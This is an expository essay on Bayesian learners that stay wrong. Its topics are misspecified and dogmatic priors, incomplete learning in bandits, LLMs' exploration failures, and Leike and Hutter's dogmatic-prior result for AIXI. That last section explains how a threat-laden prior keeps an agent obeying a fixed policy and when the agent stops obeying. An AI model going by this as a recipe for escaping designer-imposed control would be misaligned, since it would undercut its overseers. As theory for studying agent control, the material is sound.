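# When learning agents can and cannot recover from dogmatic or misspecified world models

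## How a learner updates, and three reasons it may never reach the truth

A learning agent starts with assumptions about its environment and revises them as it makes observations. A Bayesian agent's assumptions are a set of hypotheses, each with a probability that the agent updates using Bayes' rule. Such an agent can start out wrong in two ways. It may include the true hypothesis but give it a tiny probability, and if it is confident enough in something false, it may behave dogmatically, as though nothing could change its mind. Or the set may not contain the true hypothesis, in which case the agent's world model is called misspecified. More observations sometimes correct the error, but sometimes the agent stays wrong however long it observes. Mathematicians can often prove which will happen for ideal agents, but researchers mostly have to run experiments to find out for trained neural networks.

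### Updating by odds

A hypothesis here assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given any history of observations. The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses to which the learner gives any weight. A hypothesis's *prior weight*, w, is the probability the learner gives it before seeing any data. The *posterior* consists of the probabilities the learner gives the hypotheses after seeing the data.

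Bayes' rule is the step from prior to posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as zeroing and rescaling: the learner drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the surviving ones by a common factor so that the total is one again. A common factor cannot change the ratio between two survivors. Before the observation, the possibility "A is true and this observation occurs" has probability equal to A's prior weight times the probability of the observation under A, and likewise for a rival B. The ratio of those two products therefore survives the update, which gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

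posterior odds of A over B = prior odds of A over B × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Take a coin that really lands heads 60% of the time. The learner considers two hypotheses, "60% heads" and "fair", and starts out at a million to one against the true one. Each head multiplies the odds on the truth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One head and one tail together leave the truth slightly worse off (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), so it gains ground only because heads come up more often. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the expected gain per flip is

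0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201 nats

where a nat is the unit of natural logarithms: a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The learner has to make up ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. At 0.0201 a flip, the odds reach evens after about 690 flips, and after another 690 they stand near a million to one in favour of the truth. Luck matters a good deal along the way. Over 690 flips the accumulated log odds have a standard deviation of about 5.2 nats, so an unlucky learner may need a few hundred flips more.

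The delay grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds. A learner that starts at a billion to one against the truth needs about 1,030 flips to reach even odds, and one that starts at 10^100 to one needs about 11,400.

### When the weight is zero

If the prior weight is exactly zero, the odds are zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought it unreasonably rigid to resist all possible evidence, and proposed the extra requirement that if a quantity has finitely many possible values, none of them should be given probability zero. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The rule exempts matters of logic. For example, once an accurate calculation has settled the millionth digit of π, it is appropriate to give every other value for that digit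 probability zero.

Zero probabilities of this kind are easy to overlook because they usually come with the choice of a model. In Lindley's example, a scientist treats a sequence of ones and zeros only as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives probability ½ to a one on the next toss. If the scientist instead allows the coin an unknown bias, the forecast adjusts to a run of zeros but not to a strictly alternating sequence. It stays near ½ when it should be near 0 or 1, because half the outcomes so far are ones. A model in which each outcome depends on the one before can learn the alternation, but it fails on a sequence that repeats the triplet 011. At each stage, the scientist has given zero probability to the pattern that the next, larger model could have learned.

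Cromwell's rule is hard to obey when a quantity is continuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a learner who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin between 0 and 1. The probability that the bias lies in an interval is the interval's length, so the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair gets probability zero, yet the learner doesn't seem incoherent. Some philosophers reply that the hypothesis should get an infinitesimal probability, larger than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Lindley more modestly suggested that the probability density for a continuous quantity should never be zero. Every interval around the true value then has positive probability, although the true value itself, as a single point, still has probability zero.

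*Realizability* is the assumption that the true process is in the hypothesis class, and *misspecification* is the failure of that assumption. If the learner assigns the true hypothesis a probability of one in a million, that hypothesis is underweighted, which is a different and much milder problem. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, draws the same contrast for models with finitely many parameters: the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally cannot fix a wrong model.

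A misspecified learner's eventual belief depends on the *KL divergence*, the average log-likelihood that a hypothesis loses per observation compared with the true process. The 0.0201 nats above are the KL divergence of the fair coin from the 60% coin. Under standard regularity conditions, as Jewson reports, the posterior settles on the hypothesis in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, its *best approximation*. If a learner sees the 60% coin again, but its class holds only "fair" and "90% heads" at equal weight, "fair" loses an average of 0.02 nats a flip and "90% heads" loses 0.31. After a hundred flips, the expected log odds favour "fair" by about 29 nats, which is trillions to one. The learner has picked the better of its two options, but it is practically certain of something false, and more flips will only make it more certain.

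### What a small positive weight buys

A Bayesian learner can predict without choosing a single hypothesis by using a *mixture*, the average of all its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) measures the quality of such predictions by log loss. The loss for each observation is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor had given it, and these losses are summed over the sequence.

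Write ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a whole observed sequence x, and μ(x) for the probability that one member of the class, with prior weight w, gives to it. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is wμ(x). So ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x), and taking minus the logarithm of both sides proves the bound:

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + log(1/w)

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any member by at most log(1/w), where w is that member's prior weight. This bound holds for every sequence of every length, even if the true process is not in the class.

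For the learner that started at a million to one against the 60% coin, log(1/w) is 13.8 nats. For roughly the first 690 flips, it predicts almost as if the coin were fair and loses about 0.0201 nats a flip relative to the truth. Then the posterior shifts to the 60% coin and the loss stops, at a total of about 690 × 0.0201 ≈ 13.8 nats. A forecaster would lose the same amount on a single event to which it had given one chance in a million. Halving the prior weight adds a one-time loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Any such loss is negligible per observation over a long enough run, which is much of the appeal of very wide mixtures, including the universal priors that give weight to every computable hypothesis.

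The bound limits total loss but doesn't show whether the forecasts ever become right. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that they do if every event with positive probability under the true process also has positive probability under the learner's mixture, a condition called absolute continuity. With true probability one, the learner's forecasts then merge with the true ones, meaning that the largest gap between the two, over all events in the entire future, shrinks to zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) explain in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* why positive weight w on the truth is enough. The mixture then contains what game theorists call a grain of truth, so it gives every event at least w times its true probability, which implies absolute continuity.

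*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient. *Merging of Opinions*, a QuantEcon lecture with worked simulations, gives an extreme example in which one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain of 75%. Their forecasts for the next flip always differ by 45 percentage points, and their forecasts for the whole future stay as far apart as two forecasts can be.

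The learner with an evenly spread prior falls in between. Its forecast for the next flip of the 60% coin converges to 0.6. But the event "the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.6" has true probability one and probability zero under the learner's prior. No finite number of flips raises that zero, so the learner's forecasts of the entire future never merge with the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide call convergence on the next outcome weak merger, which is enough for most practical purposes, and convergence on the whole future strong merger.

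Merging also concerns predictions, so it differs slightly from *consistency*, which requires the posterior to concentrate on the truth. If two hypotheses give identical forecasts from some point on, no later data can separate them, and the learner may permanently divide its belief between them while predicting perfectly. This is harmless for a pure predictor, but it matters more for an agent that chooses actions, because two hypotheses can agree about everything the agent will see if it keeps behaving the same way and disagree about what would happen if it acted differently.

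The theorem also doesn't guarantee that forecasts converge quickly. QuantEcon simulated two agents watching 80 coins, each flipped 2,000 times. The first agent began by expecting 11% heads and the second 89%, and the coins' true chances of heads were drawn from the first agent's prior. After 2,000 flips, the distance between the two agents' forecasts of future flips still averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Convergence was slowest for coins with less than a 0.4% chance of heads, because the second agent's prior density was tiny there.

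A small positive weight on the truth therefore adds little log loss for a learner that computes its mixture exactly and only predicts. Both conditions are needed. The inequality depends on the term wμ(x) being in the sum, and a learner that only approximates the sum may lose that term. Log loss counts errors in forecasting data that arrive whatever the learner predicts. An agent that acts can do harm during its first 690 flips that later accuracy cannot undo, and its actions may also determine whether any more flips follow.

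### Three ways to stay wrong

Lasting error requires one of the assumptions behind these guarantees to fail, and they can fail in three separate places.

The truth may be absent from the hypothesis class, which is called misspecification. The learner that wavers between "fair" and "90% heads" is an example. It processes the evidence correctly, but every hypothesis it could move to is false. The harm depends on how good the best approximation in the class is and on whether the posterior concentrates on it.

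The truth may also be in the class, but the agent never gathers the evidence that would favour it. Suppose that each flip of the 60% coin costs a small fee and that flipping pays off only if the coin is biased. An agent that puts the odds of a bias at one in a million may reasonably decline to flip. It then sees no data, so its odds stay the same and it declines again the next day. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the log(1/w) bound and the merging theorem still hold, because both concern the observations the agent receives. It may forecast those observations perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it flipped the coin.

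In the remaining case, the truth is in the class and the evidence arrives, but the posterior, or whatever the learner uses in place of one, does not update properly. Suppose a learner starts from the same million-to-one prior but recomputes its odds each time from only the last hundred flips. Those flips carry about 2 nats of evidence on average, which shifts the odds by a factor of 7.5. To reach even odds, the learner would need at least 90 heads in the hundred, which a 60% coin practically never produces. It therefore remains convinced that the coin is fair after a million flips, even though it has looked at every one. An exact posterior can also fail, but only when the prior gives the truth itself no positive probability. QuantEcon cites a 1986 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that, in models with infinitely many dimensions, the posterior can fail to converge on the truth even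 when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it.

The cases that follow test this division, and some probably won't fit it neatly. For instance, a wrong model may lead an agent to collect data that make the model look right, which combines the first problem with the second.

The division is also easier to apply to some learners than to others. An explicit Bayesian agent has a written list of hypotheses and weights, so anyone can check whether the truth is on the list and how Bayes' rule would update the weights given the evidence. A trained neural network has no such list. Many networks adapt to new data in their input while their parameters stay fixed, and the forecasts of such a *learned predictor* can come close to those of a Bayesian mixture. But its "prior" is a description that researchers infer from its behaviour, and no inequality guarantees that its output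 contains a term wμ(x) for the hypothesis they have in mind. When a network does not respond to strong evidence, it can be hard to tell from its outputs alone whether it never acquired the relevant hypothesis in training or acquired it but updates badly on the evidence.

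## A gambler who abandons the better of two slot machines

The *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, is the simplest setting in which an agent can stay wrong because it stops collecting evidence. The agent repeatedly chooses among several machines, or *arms*, with unknown payout rates, and sees only what the chosen arm pays. It may pull an arm for the payout or for information, and the best arm for one purpose is often not the best for the other.

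*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied the problem to a seller who chooses among a few prices without knowing how customers will respond to each. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand. Economists call this incomplete learning and later extended the result to much more general sets of actions.

### Quitting for good

Suppose a gambler knows that an old machine pays one unit on half its pulls. A new machine pays one unit on either 70% or 30% of its pulls, and the gambler thinks the two rates are equally likely. The true rate is 70%.

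Each payout from the new machine multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each miss multiplies them by 3/7. A payout and a miss cancel, so only the difference between their numbers matters. The gambler thinks the machine has a 30% chance of being good when misses outnumber payouts by one, 15.5% when they lead by two, and 7.3% when they lead by three.

Suppose the gambler quits once misses outnumber payouts by k. To find how often that happens, let q be the chance that misses ever get one ahead. The first pull is a miss with probability 0.3, and then they are ahead at once. Otherwise payouts lead by one, and misses have to gain a step twice, which has probability q². So

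q = 0.3 + 0.7q²

which has the solutions 3/7 and 1. The smaller one applies because a 70% machine tends to pull away from the cutoff. For misses to get k ahead, they must gain a step k times over, so the chance of quitting is (3/7)^k. That is about 43% for k = 1, 18% for k = 2 and 8% for k = 3.

The gambler then returns to the old machine, whose payouts carry no information about the new one, so the odds and the decision never change again.

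Quitting can still be the right decision. If p is the probability that the new machine is good, its next pull pays 0.3 + 0.4p on average, against 0.5 for the old machine. A gambler who cares only about the next pull should therefore leave as soon as p drops below 50%. A more patient gambler will accept some losses to learn more about the new machine, but only up to a point. Suppose each payout is worth 0.9 times as much as one a round earlier, and the new machine has missed two more times than it has paid out. The probability that it is good is then 15.5%. One more pull, followed by the best possible play, gains 1.03 units over the old machine if the new one is good and loses 0.31 if it is bad. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain is 0.16 and the loss is 0.26, so quitting is better.

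The exact cutoff follows from the same reasoning. Write d for the discount factor, 0.9 in the case above. Let g be the average of d^n if the machine is good, where n is the number of pulls until misses gain one step (d^n counts as zero if they never do), and let b be the same average if it is bad. Then g = d(0.3 + 0.7g²) and b = d(0.7 + 0.3b²), taking the smaller solution each time, and the gambler is indifferent when the odds that the machine is good equal (1 − b)/(1 − g). Starting from even odds, and trying the new machine in case of a tie, the gambler does as follows:

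| Discount factor d | Quits when the probability of "good" is below | Lead of misses at quitting, k | Chance of abandoning the good machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 2 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 14.9% | 3 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 4.0% | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.43% | 7 | 0.27% |

A more patient gambler has a lower cutoff, but the cutoff stays above zero for any d below 1. If the prior weight starts below the cutoff, the gambler never tries the machine and loses 0.2 units a round forever. With d = 0.99, a prior weight of 3% is too small. At prior odds of a million to one against, the gambler would make the first pull only if 1 − d were less than about 1 in 4.4 million. Yet if the gambler could watch someone else play the machine for free, about 41 pulls would be enough to bring those odds to even.

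### An agent that keeps testing

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this trap. In each round the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, chooses the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. It therefore chooses each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is the best one (Liu and Li, 2015, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*). When misses outnumber hits by two, a gambler using this rule still pulls the new machine in about one round in six. Rounds on the old machine don't change this probability, so the gambler is certain to try the new one again eventually.

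Liu and Li proved that, with two arms and two hypotheses that give the arms different payout rates, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis eventually rises above any level short of certainty. If it stayed below some level forever, the agent would keep choosing the worse arm in a fixed share of rounds, and its total loss would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. An earlier theorem rules this out by limiting the loss, averaged over the prior, to the order of √T. The chance that the posterior falls to a hundredth of its starting value before it recovers is at most 1 in 100.

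An agent that gives the truth a small prior weight can still lose a lot before it recovers. Liu and Li measured this loss by *regret*, the expected payout an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. If the truth has a small prior weight w, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of the order of √(T/w). They proved a matching lower bound with a version of the gambler's problem in which the unknown arm pays ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. Δ shrinks as T grows, so the difference takes a long time to detect, but missing it still causes a large total loss. When w is a hundred times smaller, worst-case regret is ten times larger, while the limit on a predictor's extra log loss rises by only ln 100, or 4.6 nats. In the 70% and 30% example, a gambler who starts at a million to one against the good machine takes a million rounds on average to try it, and loses about 200,000 units while waiting.

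Liu and Li concluded that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general, though they conjectured that no other algorithm has a better worst case. Their bound assumes nothing about how the hypotheses are related, which makes it pessimistic for many practical problems. For example, a uniform prior over a fine grid of possible payout rates for many arms gives each combination of rates a tiny weight, but Thompson sampling still does well. Many combinations have the same best arm, so the agent doesn't need to identify the exact one.

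Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) studied shorter runs in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. They call a prior misspecified if it differs from the distribution that generates the problems, even if it only underweights the truth. If average payouts lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior changes the expected total payout over H rounds by at most 2H²ε, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to any event. With ε = 0.001, an agent loses at most 0.2 units over ten rounds. Over a thousand rounds the bound is 2,000 units, which is uninformative because the agent can lose at most 1,000. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that at very long horizons, a vanishingly small weight on the truth is enough. The damage is therefore likely to be worst at intermediate horizons. Liu and Li's worst-case regret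 per round, √(1/(wT)), becomes small only when T is well above 1/w.

These results require the hypothesis class to include the truth. Otherwise, the average loss per round may never shrink to zero, as Dai (2025) found in simulations in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*.

### Language models on the same task

Researchers have also given bandit problems to language models. The prompt describes the arms and lists the earlier choices and payouts, and the model chooses the next arm using only that information.

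Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on five arms, one of which paid 60% of the time and the rest 40%. They counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the model never chooses the best arm again after a given round. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in over 60% of its 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. In 5 out of 10 runs of 100 rounds, it never chose the best arm in the second half. The same happened in 48% of runs with a greedy algorithm, which tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far, and in 1% with Thompson sampling. Impatience can't justify this behaviour the way it justified the gambler's, because the prompt stated the number of rounds and the task didn't discount later payouts.

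Only GPT-4 succeeded, and only with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, gave the average payout of each arm and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With that prompt, it had suffix failures in 3% of 40 runs of 200 rounds. When the prompt listed raw results instead of averages, the rate was 12%, so part of the problem seems to be how the model adds up its evidence. When some other prompts asked GPT-4 for a probability for each arm, it no longer abandoned the best arm, but it kept choosing all five about equally often and made little use of what it had seen.

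Small models still had the problem in 2026. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B 20 times for 500 rounds. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7 (the temperature sets how random a model's output is), it ignored the best arm for the whole second half, a suffix failure, in 90% of runs. It chose the best arm in 10% of all rounds, which is consistent with two runs staying on that arm almost throughout and the other eighteen rarely choosing it, so the payouts can have had little influence on its choices. At a temperature of 1.5 there were no suffix failures, but the model still spent about a third of its rounds on worse arms. Gurjar and colleagues then had the model list several candidate actions and drew one at random, favouring the most likely ones more strongly as the run went on. This also removed the suffix failures, and the model chose the best arm 70% of the time,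 against 74% for Thompson sampling.

The same early commitment appears when the arms are other AI agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegated work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the models mostly settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often choosing the worse one.

Larger models have had more mixed results. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two arms. When both arms paid equally often, the models almost always started with the one labelled X, and early payouts tended to keep them there, which loses nothing when the arms are equal. When one arm was better, they chose it 95% to 98% of the time at the least random settings. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), reasoning brought models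 up to human levels of deliberate exploration in simple tasks with fixed payout rates, but not when the rates changed over time. Model size predicts performance less reliably. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89% of the time in *TextBandit* (2025), while the larger Qwen3-8B chose it only 38% of the time.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well players gather evidence and how well they use it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player could press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without penalty, then had to name the biased one. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the success rate lost to poor final judgments by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor choices of button by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models matched or beat humans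 at judging the evidence they had, but every model was worse than humans at choosing which button to press. The models didn't necessarily choose worse because they committed too early, since the best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button most likely to be the biased one. GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose buttons almost regardless of the evidence. The models tested go up to about the GPT-5 generation, and stronger ones released since may well do better.

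In ordinary bandits, some models fail to collect the evidence they need. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models 50 rounds with ten arms. Even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, tried only 65% of the arms on average. When they made it try every arm at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB (Upper Confidence Bound), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payout. When they asked the same model to work out the UCB values itself, it identified the right arm in 87% of cases, but in 58% of those cases it still chose the arm that looked best among those it had already tried.

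Whether training cures this depends on the measure. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the payouts it obtains, raised the share of arms that the smallest Gemma model tried by 12 percentage points. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked instead at whether models keep returning to the best arm over 300 rounds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model by rewarding it whenever its choice matched UCB's. It went from choosing the best arm 63% of the time to 86%, ahead of UCB's own 81%. But it also ignored the best arm throughout the second half in 6 of 64 runs, compared with 3 for UCB and none before training. Those counts are small, though the model's written reasoning suggests a cause. UCB's bonus for an arm is proportional to

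√(log t / N)

where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing with t until the algorithm tries it again. In 98% of its explanations, the trained model used log(N + 1) in place of log t. Under that formula, an arm's score stops changing when the model stops pulling it, just as the gambler's odds did after quitting.

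## AIXI with a prior that threatens disaster for disobedience

Unlike the gambler, who considered only two possible payout rates, AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter described this agent in 2000. It combines a universal prior with perfect planning, and researchers have treated it as a mathematical ideal of intelligence, although no computer can run it exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some universal priors still make AIXI stick to a poor policy for as long as that policy earns a little reward.

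### How AIXI chooses its actions

At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history so far and the latest action. A *policy* maps each history to the next action. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. Leike and Hutter call that outcome heaven, and a reward of 0 at every step hell.

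The usual universal prior gives an environment the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen reference machine. The mixture of all environments under such a prior is called ξ. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ and updates by Bayes' rule.

The choice of reference machine matters little for pure prediction, because a different machine changes the number of errors that a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. AIXI keeps part of this guarantee, since its estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value. But its estimates for policies it doesn't follow may stay wrong, and Leike and Hutter use this fact in their proof.

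### Building the threat

Choose any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing". Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as every action agrees with π. At the first action that disagrees, ν pays zero, and it pays zero at every step from then on. A program can compute ν from programs for ξ and π, so ν is already one of the environments in the class. Leike and Hutter simply give it much more weight:

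ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number that the designer chooses. Every environment with positive weight in ξ still has positive weight in ξ′, so the new prior is also universal. Its weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a *dogmatic prior*.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and has seen a history h. Both parts of the mixture gave this history the same probability, ν(h) = ξ(h), so the posterior weight of ν is

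½ξ(h) ÷ (½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

Every observation has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the odds on ν are the same after a billion steps as they were at the start.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so the value of following π under the mixture is its value under ξ. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) under the mixture, slightly less than ε. If π is worth more than ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent takes it, the history remains consistent with π, and the same calculation applies at the next step.

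With ε = 0.01, the agent gives ν a probability of 99.01%. If π is worth 0.3, the agent compares 0.3 for obeying with at most 0.0099 for departing, and it reaches that maximum only if ξ predicts heaven after a departure. If a departure would lead to heaven in the true environment, the agent forgoes 0.7 units a step and never finds out. For this π, any threat with a probability above 70% is enough to keep the agent obedient, because departing is then worth less than 0.3.

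Patience made the gambler test for longer, but it doesn't help here because a more patient agent also cares more about endless punishment. The theorem holds for any discounting whose weights on future rewards have a finite sum.

The model is not misspecified, because a true environment with weight w in ξ still has positive weight, (ε/2)w, in ξ′. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof that makes this easier to see. Each environment gets a twin that matches it along π and pays zero after any departure, and a fraction 1 − ε of the environment's weight moves to the twin. With ε = 0.01, the odds on the twin are at least 99 to 1. Evidence gathered along π can rule out an environment only together with its twin, since both make the same predictions there. The agent can therefore learn exactly how the world responds to π and still be 99% sure that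 departing from π would end all reward.

While the agent follows π, its forecasts are identical to those of the ordinary mixture, so the threat adds nothing to its log loss. If the agent departed from π once and received any reward, the probability of ν would immediately drop to zero. The model class contains the true environment and the agent updates correctly by Bayes' rule, but it never makes the observation that would correct its false belief.

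### What AIXI's optimality depended on

Suppose AIXI guesses a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong, for an average reward of 1/3. Random guessing would average 1/2. With a dogmatic prior for π and ε below 1/3, AIXI follows π and averages 1/3. If the sequence is computable, AIXI eventually predicts which of π's guesses will be wrong but makes them anyway. Leike and Hutter point out that in a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can similarly keep AIXI on any arm with a positive average payout.

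The result extends to every computable policy π. For any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is within that margin of π's value in all environments, including uncomputable ones. Discounting makes rewards after some step k negligible, and there are only finitely many histories up to that step. The ordinary mixture gives π a positive value after each of them, so the designer can set ε below the smallest of those values. AIXI then copies π for the first k steps, and later rewards are too small to push its value outside the margin.

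Dogmatic priors undermine a well-known measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum with a suitable dogmatic prior, because the prior can make it follow a policy that scores badly. They also kept AIXI fixed and changed the prior used for scoring. If the scoring prior gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores at most ε and any policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. Under another universal prior, a policy of doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum.

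Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal* whatever its prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, so it cannot distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. If a rival policy did better than a policy π in some environment, the two would have to choose different actions at some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so π is still Pareto optimal.

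Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference machine. Their theorem shows only that bad universal priors exist, but this rules out any proof that AIXI behaves well merely because its prior is universal. They call the machines that produce these bad priors unnatural, though with ε = 0.01 such a machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary one.

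### When the threat stops working

The guarantee that the agent obeys π ends once π's expected value falls below ε. The agent then has almost no reward to lose by deviating, and it will deviate if ξ assigns a high enough expected value to another action. A trainer could in principle get a dogmatic AIXI to stop following π by withholding nearly all reward for obedience, but the smaller ε is, the more consistently the trainer must withhold it.

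An agent that cares only about its next reward also escapes in the bit-guessing task. When π is about to guess wrong, the agent expects zero reward whether it obeys or disobeys, so the threat does not deter it. An agent with a longer horizon still expects an average reward of about 1/3 over the steps ahead, and it won't risk losing that by disobeying.

The most important exception is the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved in 2005 that if a Bayesian agent considers only ergodic processes with finitely many states, its value converges to the best possible, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that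 account for nearly all of the discounted value. Leike explains that it has to grow because, with a fixed horizon, a long enough punishment is practically as bad as an endless one, so a dogmatic prior can again deter the agent from ever disobeying.

Both the real world and every environment in the agent's hypothesis class must be ergodic. This restriction prevents the agent from believing in hells that don't exist, but it assumes that the real world contains none. If that assumption is false, the agent's hypothesis class is misspecified, and the agent will underestimate the danger of irreversible actions.

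Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested a dogmatic prior on a simulated approximation of AIXI with a short list of hypotheses and a limited planning horizon. The agent started in the corner of a grid where, in the standard set-up, one tile gives a reward of 100 three-quarters of the time. Under its prior, the adjacent squares were very probably traps that would give a reward of −5 per step forever. Waiting in the corner gave −1 per step. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and never earned a positive reward. With those rewards, a trap probability above about 95% would deter even an agent that expected to reach the reward tile in one step. The run illustrates the theorem in a finite setting, but it doesn't show how often such priors would arise by accident, because Aslanides built this one to produce the behaviour.

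### Good priors also lead to too little exploration

Replacing a dogmatic prior with a more sensible one helps, but it does not guarantee asymptotic optimality. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in its class, its value converges to the best value it could still achieve from its current position. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proves that AIXI can be suboptimal whatever its prior. Leike presents a later version of the result, in which any prior over a class that includes all computable environments has some environment where, from some point on, AIXI's value stays ½ below the optimum. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect" because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops looking for a better one.

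Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a worked example with a short list of hypotheses. A safe action always pays ½. A second action pays 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability ½ to "it never starts paying" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step, and its discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent experiments. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "never" is now 102/103, and any further attempt is worth at most

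102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

where 0.45 is the value of losing one step's reward and then playing safe. The agent never tries again. If the second action starts paying at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could have earned from then on.

This prior contains no threat of disaster, and the agent is right to stop exploring given what it believes, as the impatient gambler was. The agent can lose more under the dogmatic prior theorem because it may never explore at all, whereas with the ordinary prior in Orseau's result it explores for a while and may find something good before it stops.

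### Making the agent explore

One remedy is for a human operator to take over the agent's actions during an initial learning phase. This works very well for the prior ξ′, because a single forced departure that earns a reward eliminates ν. But it is hard to know when to stop. A different ν could tolerate any behaviour for the first N steps and punish departures only after that, so a learning phase of N steps would not change the odds on this environment. A long enough phase might work for any particular prior, but for every length there is a universal prior that it fails to correct. The operator therefore needs some assurance that the prior isn't of this kind, but an operator who knew the prior was good would have little need for a forced phase. The method is most useful when the prior is reasonable but puts too much weight on a few threats that the operator can safely test.

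The alternative is to make the agent explore permanently. Occasional random actions are not enough in a class of environments this large. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent exploring at step t with probability 1/t may miss features of the world that are visible only at exponentially growing intervals. The agents that succeed commit to exploring for many steps at a time.

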